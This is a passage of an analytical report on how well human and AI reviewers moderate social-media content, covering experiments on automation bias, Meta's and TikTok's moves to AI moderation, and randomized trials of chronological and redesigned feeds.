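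None of the services has published such a test. Li and colleagues' experiment on YouTube, described earlier, had a comparison group, but software alone decided which videos to move down the list. Community Notes comes closest to isolating human judgement, because volunteers choose the posts and rate the corrections, and the scoring model does not assess what is true. Its effect on views is also the smallest of those measured here, though that may be due more to the limits of attaching a note than to the people who write it. Demoting a post based on the same ratings might reduce its views much further.

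Such a test would also have to run long enough. If YouTube had stopped using raters for two weeks, it might have seen no difference, because the classifier would still have applied their past scores. The loss would become visible only when a new rumour appeared that was unlike anything they had rated.

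## How well do human overseers judge, and do AI reviewers judge better?

The falls in exposure on YouTube and Facebook are weak evidence about how often reviewers are right. Measuring that requires comparing individual decisions with correct answers, as researchers have done in hiring, lending and forecasting, where they can find out how each case turned out. Meta claims that its AI reviewers already make fewer mistakes than people.

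### Professionals with a biased adviser

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct an AI that discriminated. They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany solve as many sums as they could in five minutes. They also gave each person a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and let them decide how much to pay back. The researchers then trained AI models to predict both results from personal characteristics. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

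Next, 1,411 professionals from banking and human resources (HR) each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair to lend to or hire. About a third worked without AI, a third with the fair AI and a third with the generic AI. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

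| | Bankers: points repaid per 100 lent | HR staff: sums solved by the person hired |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 109 | 59 |
| Generic AI, actual choices | 110 | 60 |
| Generic AI, if they had followed its advice | 120 | 65 |
| Fair AI, actual choices | 107 | 60 |
| Fair AI, if they had followed its advice | 115 | 61 |

Professionals without an AI did about as well as random choice, and having an AI did not help. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, professionals chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time. The table may overstate how much better they would have done by following the AI's ratings, because the researchers did not test the models on a separate group of applicants.

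The AI still changed who got the jobs and loans. Without it, a woman had about a 54% chance of being preferred to an otherwise similar man. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the conference version of the study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that this advantage disappeared with the fair AI and became a disadvantage with the generic one. The longer report instead describes a smaller gender gap with either AI, and a clear reversal only among male professionals. Both versions report that the generic AI led professionals to choose Italians less often.

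The EU Policy Lab (2025), which ran the experiment, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination, and the results support this. The finding that professionals followed fair and biased advice equally often is less informative, because they barely followed either.

Participants also had little insight into their own behaviour. Those who said they relied on the AI were no more likely to follow it, and people with the biased AI considered it about as fair as the others considered theirs. Asking reviewers is therefore unlikely to show a company whether they are really checking the software.

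In follow-up interviews, 13 participants generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. The generic AI recommended more profitable applicants than the fair AI did, so a loyal employee had a reason to tolerate its bias. Staff at a video service face a similar conflict when the ranking that holds attention best also repeats distressing videos.

### People who adjust a forecast

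Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, most of them students at ETH Zurich, to predict how American pupils had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each of 20 pupils, such as family background and favourite subject. Before each group of five pupils, they chose whether to get advice from a statistical model or from another person. They knew that each source was wrong by 15 to 20 percentile points on average, but not that the researchers had selected human forecasts within two points of the model's.

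For 108 participants, the advice automatically became their answer, while the other 184 could change it first. The first group chose the model 66% of the time, and the second chose it seven percentage points more often. Being able to make changes also raised participants' average confidence in their answers from 41 to 48 out of 100.

*Putting a Human in the Loop*, by Sele and Chugunova on Oxford Law Blogs, reports that human overseers made forecasts less accurate by changing them. The overseers changed a model's advice less than a human's, although the two were almost identical. They were also less likely to change advice that was badly wrong than advice that was slightly wrong, and when they did change badly wrong advice, they made smaller changes. Sele and Chugunova describe this as a failure to act as an emergency brake.

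A likely reason is that participants saw only the facts the model had used. The model makes its largest errors when a profile is misleading, for instance when a pupil who seems likely to struggle comes near the top. The same profile will mislead a person too. Participants might have improved the forecasts if they had known something extra, such as the pupil's recent marks.

The experiment also gives some support to the sceptics' argument that a weak check can increase harm. Being able to intervene made people more willing to use the model and more confident in the result, but their interventions made the result worse.

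### Automation bias in practice

These two experiments seem to contradict each other. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals in their experiment showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow software even when it gives good advice, while Sele and Chugunova found signs of automation bias.

Figures from real workplaces look more like automation bias. Prison staff in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, staff agree with the system 96.8% of the time, although only about 18% of the inmates it classes as likely to reoffend do so. Suppose it assesses 1,000 inmates and classes 100 as likely to reoffend, of whom 82 will not. Staff would change only 32 of the 1,000 assessments, so even if every change corrected one of those 82 errors, 50 inmates would keep the wrong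 label. Some of those labels may have been reasonable when staff confirmed them, since nobody can know who will reoffend.

Recruiters may be just as compliant. The 90% rate reported in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026) is far above the 55% that Gaudeul and colleagues found among professionals doing a similar task.

How people enter their decisions could explain part of the difference. RisCanvi's users see its assessment first, then press one button to confirm it or another to change it. The paper on AI errors suggests that the assessment acts as an anchor, because staff never have to form a judgement of their own. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study had to choose between two people each time, with no choice already filled in. Workplaces add other pressures, such as heavy caseloads and the fear of having to justify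 an override.

### What carries over to feeds

Judging an existing video against a written rule is in some ways easier than predicting how somebody will behave, as recruiters and prison officers must. Reviewers should also be better than Sele and Chugunova's participants at correcting the software when it has missed the context.

Human reviewers will do worse if they have only a few seconds and see only what the classifier saw. A video that promotes starvation but looks like fitness advice may get past both the classifier and a hurried reviewer. To catch it, the reviewer might need to see the comments, the creator's other videos or the searches that led people to it.

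These experiments tested item-by-item review. None required anyone to notice that a feed had become repetitive, and they provide little evidence about how well a manager would judge a change to the ranking.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Like the classifier described earlier, a reviewer can be right about most items and still be wrong about most of the items they flag. Suppose 1% of items break the rules. A reviewer catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 items:

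- 1,000 break the rules, and the reviewer flags 800 of them
- 99,000 do not, and the reviewer flags 4,950 of them

The reviewer flagged 5,750 items, and only 800 of those flags (about 14%) were correct. Yet the reviewer judged almost 95% of all the items correctly. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a reviewer, because someone who never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time without protecting anyone.

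The result depends heavily on which videos the reviewer checks. The earlier classifier flagged 24,400 videos a day, of which 4,500 were harmful. If the same reviewer checks only the flagged videos, they will correctly confirm 3,600 as harmful and wrongly confirm 995, so 78% of the confirmed flags are correct. This share is higher than before only because harmful videos make up 18% of the queue instead of 1%. The calculation assumes the reviewer finds the classifier's mistakes no harder to recognise than other harmless videos.

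Comparing human and AI reviewers is unfair if they have judged different queues. If people get the difficult items that software could not decide, they will make more mistakes even if they are better judges.

### The case for AI review

AI reviewers' clearest advantage is speed. In the earlier example of review by popularity, reviewers caught 80% of harmful videos but a queue delayed their decisions, and views of harmful videos fell by 41.6%. An AI reviewer that decided as soon as a video reached the threshold would prevent as many views if it caught only 58% of the harmful videos (0.58 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.416). A service that mainly aims to reduce exposure to harmful videos could reasonably prefer a fast reviewer to a slower, more accurate one.

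AI reviewers can also be more consistent. Two people may read the same rule differently, and one person may apply it differently at the end of a shift. An AI model doesn't get tired, and when the rule changes, engineers can update the model at once instead of retraining thousands of staff. But if a model misclassifies a phrase, it will repeat the mistake in every post that contains it, whereas the mistakes of many different reviewers partly cancel out.

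AI reviewers may also cover more languages than human reviewers do. A company may employ hundreds of reviewers who read Spanish and very few who read Tigrinya. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, language models are supposed to cover more languages than older classifiers and to cope better with satire and changing slang. A model that reads Tigrinya adequately could be a large improvement for people whose posts nobody at the company can read, but only if the company has checked how well the model handles the language.

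AI review would also spare people some of the distress described earlier. Social Media Today reported that when Meta announced its plans in March 2026, it gave repetitive reviews of graphic content as an example of work better suited to AI. Its other examples were drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing their tactics.

### How a language model applies a rule

Suppose a service wants to stop recommending videos that glamorise self-harm. Its staff write instructions for a language model, defining "glamorise", listing exceptions such as accounts of recovery, and giving examples of both. Software then adds each video's transcript, caption and some still images. The model returns a label and, if engineers request it, the part of the rule it applied.

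To check the model, several trained reviewers independently label a set of videos, and a specialist settles their disagreements. Engineers compare the model's labels with the resulting labels, counting the harmful videos it missed separately from the harmless ones it flagged. They then examine the model's mistakes, revise its instructions and test it again on new videos, because the revised instructions could work only on the examples they have already studied.

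The people who label the test set decide what counts as a mistake. If they mislabel 5% of videos, a model that is always right will appear to be wrong 5% of the time, and a model that makes the same errors they do will appear perfect. A model is more likely to share their errors if it has learned from similar people. The Decoder reports that Meta trains its models on reviewers' past decisions, so the models could learn some of the reviewers' systematic errors, and a test labeled by the same kind of reviewer would not reveal them.

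Rare violations also make testing harder. If 1% of videos break a rule, a random sample of 2,000 would contain only about 20 violations. If the model caught 16 of them, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to over 90%. Engineers therefore have reason to add extra violations to the test set, but the test set then no longer has the same mix of videos as the service.

### Meta replaces reviewers with AI

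In 2017, Meta began using AI to find extremist and violent posts, according to Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). In March 2026, the company said it would deploy more advanced systems over the next few years, once they consistently performed better than its current methods, and would rely less on outside contractors. People would still write the policies, train and evaluate the models, and make the most complex decisions. These include final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026).

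*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI was already doing about half of the review work by June, and that Meta planned to raise this to 90% by the end of the year. These figures are shares of tasks, not of staff as the title suggests, and The Decoder says the target of more than 90% applies only to some types of content. Both articles summarise a Financial Times report. The Decoder adds that Meta expects to save billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that cost is the reason and says the quality of its decisions has improved.

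Meta's evidence comes from internal tests in which, it says, the new systems made on average 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing its rules and found 10% more real violations. Infobae points out that no one has independently verified these figures, and that the published accounts do not explain what counted as a mistake or which languages the tests covered.

### What "13% fewer mistakes" could mean

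The reviewer in the base-rate example flagged 800 of the 1,000 violations and also flagged 4,950 harmless items. An AI that finds 10% more violations would flag 880 violations. The number of harmless items the AI would flag depends on what Meta means by a mistake and which items Meta used for the test.

| | Violations flagged | Harmless items flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
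| Human reviewer | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| AI, if the share of its flags that are wrong is 13% lower | 880 | 2,625 | 25% |
| AI, if it makes 13% fewer wrong decisions on ordinary items | 880 | 4,360 | 17% |
| AI, if it makes 13% fewer wrong decisions on a test set in which half the items are violations | 880 | 9,650 | 8% |

In the last row, the AI flags almost twice as many harmless items as the person, even though both of Meta's claims are true. Suppose the test set has 500 violations and 500 harmless items. The person misses 100 violations and wrongly flags 25 harmless items, for a total of 125 mistakes. The AI misses 60 violations, so it can wrongly flag about 49 harmless items and still make 13% fewer mistakes. On the service, where harmless items outnumber violations by 99 to 1, the AI's extra wrongful flags would far outnumber the extra violations it catches.

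Meta's wording refers to mistakes made when enforcing against violating content, which fits the second row best. Meta could easily settle this by publishing the number of items of each kind in the test and the number that people and AI each got wrong.

An AI reviewer can also make fewer mistakes than people overall but more in some languages. Suppose people make mistakes equally often in every language. If the AI makes 20% fewer mistakes than they do on the 90% of posts in widely used languages, and 50% more on the other 10%, it makes 13% fewer overall (0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 50 = 13). According to Infobae, Meta has said it will rely mainly on AI only when it consistently beats the company's current methods in all tests. This promise protects speakers of smaller languages only if Meta tests those languages separately.

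The number of decisions matters too. If AI reviewers make 13% fewer mistakes per item but check twice as many items as people did, the total number of mistakes rises by 74% (2 × 0.87 = 1.74). Users could then be right that wrongful removals had become more common, even though each decision was more reliable.

### What Meta's employees say

In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that the change had caused widespread errors. They complained that the AI misses nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and removes posts that it should leave up (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). They also described "skeleton teams", some with only half their former staff, and said that users had more trouble getting mistakes corrected. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed.

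Arab48 reports that Meta's system combines language models with older classifiers, and that people inside the company struggle to explain some of its decisions. Some employees said that AI helped Meta deflect attention from controversial decisions about political posts. Meta denies that it enforces its rules according to users' politics.

These employees spoke anonymously, and some may resent that colleagues lost their jobs. Meta has billions of dollars a year at stake. Both accounts could be accurate, because an AI that does better on average may still do badly on the political and non-English posts the employees described.

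Figures from Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, don't settle the question either. Infobae reports that the group recorded 657 incidents in 44 countries in the first half of 2026, of which 514 were on Meta's platforms. It had counted 210 on Meta in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose almost fivefold. Other summaries, such as *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), attribute all 657 to Meta. Either way, the rise could be partly because more people know about the group and report cases to it. Some of the removals may also have been correct or legally required. Meta said that most of those in Brazil followed court orders or election rules.

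### What appeals can measure

The reversal rate, the share of appeals that succeed, is a poor estimate of how often a company's original decisions were wrong, although each successful appeal does identify a decision that the company accepts was wrong.

Suppose a service removes 1,000 posts, and 100 of the removals are mistakes. Of the people whose posts were wrongly removed, 40% appeal, compared with 5% of the others. That produces 40 justified appeals and 45 unjustified ones. If the service grants 90% of the justified appeals and 5% of the unjustified ones, it will reverse about 38 of the 85 appealed decisions, or 45%, even though only 10% of all the removals were mistakes.

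The bias can also go in the opposite direction. If the same AI model reviews the appeals, it may repeat its original mistakes and reverse almost no decisions. If the company hides the appeal form, fewer people will use it, so the number of reversals will fall even though users are worse off. When a reviewer wrongly leaves a harmful video in the feed, nobody appeals on behalf of viewers, because the person who posted it has no reason to complain.

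Repro Uncensored collected 296 cases in which users had appealed, and could document a reply in only 98 of them, according to Infobae. A reply does not mean the decision was reversed, and it is unclear whether a person wrote any of the replies. In June 2026 the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, recommended that Meta give clearer explanations to people whose accounts it disables and have humans review difficult appeals.

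Companies would learn more if independent experts rejudged a random sample of all decisions, including decisions to leave items up. Companies could do this for human and AI decisions in each language. The experts should not know who made the original decision, since they might be more forgiving of a colleague.

### TikTok's automated removals

TikTok is making a similar change. In August 2025 it announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026 and says automated technology removed over 97% of them.

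This figure measures how much of the work software does, not how well it does it, though it is sometimes taken as a sign that the service hardly needs people. It leaves out harmful videos that nobody removed and counts wrongful removals along with correct ones. The remaining 3% could still amount to more than five million videos in three months, and they may be the harder cases. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated videos for TikTok for three years, told Elton that human moderators protect the public from what the software misses.

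If TikTok cut human reviewers who had been finding harmful videos that software could not, the automated share of removals would rise. TikTok would look more efficient on this measure even though more harmful videos were getting through.

### Keeping human judgement independent

People and AI can check each other's work only if they make different mistakes. In the base-rate example, a person judged each of the classifier's 24,400 flagged videos, and 78% of the flags they confirmed were correct. If automation bias leads the reviewer to accept half of the flags without really looking, they will keep 4,050 harmful videos out of the feed, but also about 10,450 harmless ones, over ten times as many as before. Only 28% of the confirmed flags will then be correct.

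A service can reduce this risk by hiding the AI's label until the reviewer has decided. This takes longer than confirming a label the reviewer can already see, so the service might do it only for a random sample and for the kinds of content where mistakes matter most. If reviewers disagree with the AI much more often when they cannot see its label, some of their usual agreement is probably due to automation bias.

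AI review is easiest to justify for content that people agree about and find distressing to watch, such as new copies of graphic videos that reviewers have already judged. It is much harder to justify for political speech, unfamiliar slang and languages for which Meta has not published separate results. In those areas, Meta's 13% average does not justify dismissing the people who can tell when the AI is wrong.

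## Does a changed feed leave people better off?

The people who oversee a recommender can order a change to everyone's feed, such as sorting posts by time or moving hostile ones down. Researchers have tested several such changes on randomly chosen users and compared those users with others who kept the usual ranking. These experiments can show how a change affects users, but not whether overseers would choose a good change or notice when it stopped working.

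Most of the researchers were studying politics rather than health. They wanted to know whether feeds increase affective polarization, which is dislike of the other party's supporters. They often measured it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Only some of the researchers also asked about mood or life satisfaction.

Researchers usually report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ. Suppose half the people with an unchanged feed score above a certain level of life satisfaction. If a new feed raises everyone's score by 0.1 standard deviations, about 54% will be above that level. If it raises scores by 0.03, about 51% will.

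### Sorting Facebook and Instagram by time

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave randomly chosen users a chronological feed (newest posts first) during the 2020 US election (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part between October and December, according to Princeton SPIA (2023). All were American adults who had accepted an invitation at the top of their feeds.

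The chronological feed reduced the time people spent on the services by about a fifth. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that participants with the usual ranking spent 73% more time a day than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more (1.37 ÷ 1.73 ≈ 0.79). Some of the time saved went to other apps. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that participants spent about two more hours on TikTok over the study and nearly six more on YouTube.

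The mix of posts changed too. The chronological figures below apply the university's reported percentage changes to the average shares.

| Share of feed | Facebook, average | Facebook, chronological | Instagram, average | Instagram, chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political content | 13.5% | 15.6% | 5.3% | 5.6% |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | 4.4% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Uncivil content | 3.2% | 1.8% | 1.6% | No fall |

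If the number of posts people saw on Facebook fell in proportion to their time there, they still saw about a third more untrustworthy content in total (0.79 × 1.69 ≈ 1.34), but less than half as much uncivil content (0.79 × 0.57 ≈ 0.45).

Despite these changes, Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on affective polarization, disagreement over issues, political knowledge or other key attitudes. They had enough participants to detect a change in affective polarization of about 0.03 standard deviations, so any effect they missed was probably small.

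Other experiments in the same project had similar results. When researchers removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds, content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6% and political news by more than half, according to the University of Texas at Austin. Political attitudes did not change measurably, but participants knew less about the news, probably because reshares had also brought them reliable reporting. In another experiment, researchers cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third, and Iyer reports no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes.

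Meta helped design all these studies. The project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, called them rigorous but said that Meta had "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers".

### How people feel while they scroll

A survey weeks later may miss a feeling that lasts only a few minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* therefore surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 about individual tweets. The researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

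The ranked tweets made readers angrier (by 0.27 standard deviations) and slightly sadder and more anxious. They also made readers slightly happier (by 0.12), so the ranking seems to have selected for strong feeling in general. Readers also felt worse about the other party (by 0.17). They slightly preferred the ranking's choices overall, but not its political tweets.

The researchers also picked the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. This list was less hostile than Twitter's ranking, largely because it left out tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own party fell, but hostility towards the other party stayed about the same. Breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones avoided most of this one-sidedness. However, the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and nobody used the list as a feed.

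In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed people's feeds as they used them. In summer 2024, they recruited American Democrats and Republicans who used X and saw at least some political posts. Participants installed a browser extension that sent their feed to a server, where a language model checked the posts for eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party or support for political violence. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight.

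After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts down for some participants and added more for others. Each group had its own comparison group with an unchanged feed, and 1,256 people finished the study. The extension also placed short questions in the feed, so the researchers could measure feelings during the week of changes and after it. All effects in the table except exposure are in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

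| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Anger while scrolling | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while scrolling | −3.7 | +4.4 |
| Warmth towards the other party while scrolling | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards | +2.1 | −2.5 |

When participants looked back over the week, the groups did not differ significantly in the emotions they reported. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that the emotional effects were probably short-lived. Someone who opens X every day and is slightly less angry each time still benefits, even if the effect fades by the end of the day.

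Participants saw about 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile. Moving hostile posts down the feed removed about 15 of these, while adding hostile posts contributed only about four, yet the effects were similar in size. An extra hostile post may matter more than a missing one, but the similarity could also be due to chance. The lasting gain in warmth could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 points.

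The researchers found no significant change in how much people posted, liked or reposted, or in how long they stayed. About three-quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience, so probably only a few guessed what answers the researchers hoped for.

### Life satisfaction after seven weeks

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, asked people directly about their life satisfaction. In summer 2023, they randomly assigned active American users of X to the ranked "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed. They paid participants to stay on the assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. Before the experiment, 76% had used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of turning the ranking on and turning it off separately.

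Neither switch significantly changed well-being. People who turned the ranking on scored 0.03 standard deviations lower than those who kept the chronological feed. Based on the published figures, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 lower to 0.04 higher. For people who turned the ranking off, the range is roughly 0.05 lower to 0.03 higher. So for the average active user, seven weeks with one feed or the other makes little difference to life satisfaction as measured by this survey.

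Political opinions changed when people turned the ranking on, but showed no comparable change in the other direction when people turned it off. Among users who had been on the chronological feed, 25% of those who switched to the ranked feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Those who switched also gave higher priority to issues such as immigration and crime, and became less favourable to Ukraine's president.

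Gauthier and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The ranking showed users more posts from conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. After seven weeks, 11.7% of those who had turned the ranking on followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had not. In a chronological feed, the first group would see 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the second. If people in the first group turned the ranking off, they would keep seeing many of the same activists.

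Another explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment were easier to influence. They were older and were more likely to have a degree. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but the researchers could not adjust for personality.

Whether a more conservative opinion leaves someone worse off depends on one's politics. But people on any side should be concerned by the finding that a few weeks of ranking can shift opinions and that turning the ranking off does not shift them back, since the next owner of a service may favour different views.

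### Six months of redesigned feeds

A chronological feed is only one alternative to engagement ranking. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, compared five others, three of which they chose through a competition among researchers. A browser extension applied them to Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time, from September 2024 to February 2025. Each of the 9,386 American adults in the sample got one of the five designs or the usual ranking.

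Two designs reordered existing posts. One moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and the other also moved down insults and moral outrage. Two more designs replaced political posts, one with posts that a language model predicted both Democrats and Republicans would value, and the other with posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties. The last added news that matched the user's interests, from 95 credible outlets with varied politics.

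| Outcome | Average effect of the five designs |
|---|---|
| Affective polarization | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Gap in warmth between own party and the other | −1.5 points out of 100 |
| Trust in other people | +1.7 points out of 100 |
| Reported experience of the services | −0.038 standard deviations |
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
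| Well-being | No significant effect |

People spent only about 15 seconds less per day on the three services combined. This is little evidence that a less divisive feed would ruin the companies, although the extension changed feeds only on computers and most people use social media mainly on phones.

Participants became slightly less hostile to the other party but also cooled towards their own, which not everyone would consider an improvement. They also reported slightly worse experiences on the services. Most of that decline came from two designs, one that added news and one that challenged stereotypes. Yet adding news also significantly reduced polarization, which only one other design did. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news may have upset people, and that both designs may have displaced posts they valued.

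The most promising design moved constructive posts up and hostile ones down. It reduced polarization about as much as adding news did (0.042 standard deviations against 0.044), without a significant decline in people's experience. Piccardi and colleagues tested a similar change, and both experiments found warmer feelings towards the other party.

The polarization result still calls for caution. The researchers chose ten main outcomes in advance. If none of the designs had an effect and the outcomes were independent, there would still be about a 40% chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level. Three of the ten were significant, and all five designs were estimated to reduce polarization, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the effect is small, and only 3,739 people answered the final survey. The team's announcement, Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible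 to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, calls the work an initial paper.

### Why the results seem to conflict

The disagreement about polarization is partly a matter of wording. Guess and colleagues tested a chronological feed and reported no significant effect, in an experiment that could detect effects as small as about 0.03 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues tested redesigned feeds and reported a significant effect of 0.027 standard deviations. The chronological feed could have had an effect that size without Guess and colleagues being able to detect it.

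The studies also changed the feed in different ways. Sorting Facebook's feed by time removed some hostile posts but added more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and these effects may have partly cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues moved only the posts they suspected of causing hostility.

The X feeds had more hostility to remove than the Facebook feeds. On Facebook, the chronological feed cut uncivil content by 43%, but only 3.2% of the feed was uncivil, so this affected about 1.4 posts in every 100. On X, cutting hostile posts by 91% affected nearly 10 in every 100. The gap is large enough to matter, even though the two studies defined hostility differently and the X study had selected people who saw political posts.

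The studies also took place under different conditions. Meta made emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election in late 2020, so the comparison group's feed was probably calmer than normal. X had a new owner by the time Gauthier and colleagues studied it, and Piccardi and colleagues studied it as an election approached. A company can also change its ranking during an experiment without telling the researchers.

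The length of an experiment also matters. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that people take about three months to adjust to a new ranking. A week-long experiment may therefore capture a first reaction that later fades, or miss an effect that takes longer to develop. Seven weeks was long enough for users of X to follow new accounts, but it may be short compared with the years many people had already spent with a ranked feed. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this could be why earlier researchers found no political effect when they turned off Facebook's ranking.

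### What an average can hide

These experiments give little reason to expect that changing a feed will make the average adult noticeably happier. They provide much weaker evidence about people who are seriously harmed by a feed.

Suppose 1% of users have an eating disorder, and a new ranking raises their well-being by one standard deviation, a very large improvement. If it affects nobody else, average well-being rises by 0.01 standard deviations. That is well within the margin of error of the X experiment, so the researchers would report no significant effect. To detect the benefit, they would have to recruit people with eating disorders and analyse their results separately.

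They would also have to test a relevant change. None of these five studies limited how often a feed showed content about dieting, self-harm or sadness, the kind of repetition the European Commission objects to on TikTok.

We can learn even less about children from these studies. Guess, Piccardi, Stray and their colleagues enrolled only adults, as did the Twitter study, and the average participant in the X experiment was about 50. A 14-year-old who watches short videos uses recommenders so differently from a 50-year-old who reads X for news that a null result for the adult is hardly reassuring about the child.

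Sleep is another gap in the evidence. A feed that keeps someone up until two in the morning might cause tiredness or missed lessons before it affects their answers about life satisfaction, if it affects them at all. Time spent on a service is a poor substitute for measuring these effects. When people spent a fifth less time on Facebook and Instagram, they may have slept more, but some of them spent part of that time on YouTube instead.

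### Changing one feed or everyone's

In all the experiments that changed feeds, the participants were a tiny minority of users. Their friends kept the usual ranking, so posts those friends saw and reshared could still reach a participant's chronological feed. Iyer notes that Guess and colleagues acknowledged this limitation.

The people who write posts also had no reason to change what they wrote. Suppose a politician has a million followers, and 1,000 of them join an experiment that hides her insults. Her insults lose 0.1% of their audience, which she would probably not notice. If the service hid them from everyone, she would lose most of the audience for them and might try another tone. Stray and colleagues expect such changes to make a redesigned ranking more effective when a whole service adopts it. They also expect less hostile users to share less hostile material, which would improve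 their friends' feeds.

That is plausible for a ranking that rewards constructive posts, but adopting a chronological feed for everyone could make things worse. If a user follows 20 accounts that each post once a day, and one of them starts posting 20 times a day, its share of the feed rises from 5% to 51% (20 ÷ 39). Publishers gain little from flooding the feed while only a few users sort by time. If everyone sorted by time, the accounts that posted most often would get the most exposure, and others would have to post more to be seen.

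Trials on individuals can therefore understate a change's benefits or harms. As with Community Notes, a company could learn more by introducing the change in randomly chosen countries. It would need several countries in each group, because otherwise an election or war in one country could explain the result.

### What this means for feeds without profiling

European law requires a feed option that doesn't use profiling, and a chronological feed of followed accounts can meet this requirement. The American experiments therefore give some idea of what users get when they choose that option.

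On Facebook, users with a changed feed would probably see less incivility but more content from untrustworthy sources. The gains look clearer on X, where Gauthier and colleagues compared the first 100 posts that users would have seen in each feed.

| Share of posts on X, 2023 | Ranked feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| News organisations | 11.3% | 26.7% |
| Political activists | 27.3% | 21.5% |
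| Entertainment accounts | 51.6% | 42.4% |

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found that more news does not necessarily make a feed more pleasant. But a feed with more news is closer to what people said they wanted when they followed those accounts. The Twitter study also suggests that a chronological feed would make readers less angry but show them slightly fewer tweets that made them happy.

A commentator for Tech Policy Press argued after the Facebook results that a chronological feed is not a reasonable alternative, because users like the content less, see more from untrustworthy sources and leave sooner. Leaving sooner is a drawback only if the extra time would have been well spent. The rise in untrustworthy content is a real problem, but a service could reduce it without profiling users by demoting sources known for false stories, even in a feed sorted mainly by time.

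Gauthier and colleagues' finding about followed accounts suggests another limit. People who turn off the ranking after years of use still follow accounts that it helped them choose. Services could record which accounts users followed after seeing them recommended, and offer to unfollow those accounts when users turn off the ranking. They could also let new users choose a feed before showing them any recommendations.

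Few people may switch feeds. In 2023, 24% of active American users of X said they used its chronological feed, which had a prominent tab, though the ranked feed was the default. The share could be lower where a service hides the option in its settings, or higher among people who have just learned that the option exists. The American figure also may not hold in Europe.

The people who had chosen the chronological feed were also more likely to have a degree and to use X for serious news. They may have needed protection less than those who stayed with the default. If a chronological feed reduces a harm by 20% for each person who uses it, and 24% of people use it, the harm falls by 4.8% overall (0.24 × 20%). It falls by even less if the people most at risk are the least likely to switch. Changing the default ranking would reach them too, so it is more important to test the effect on them first.
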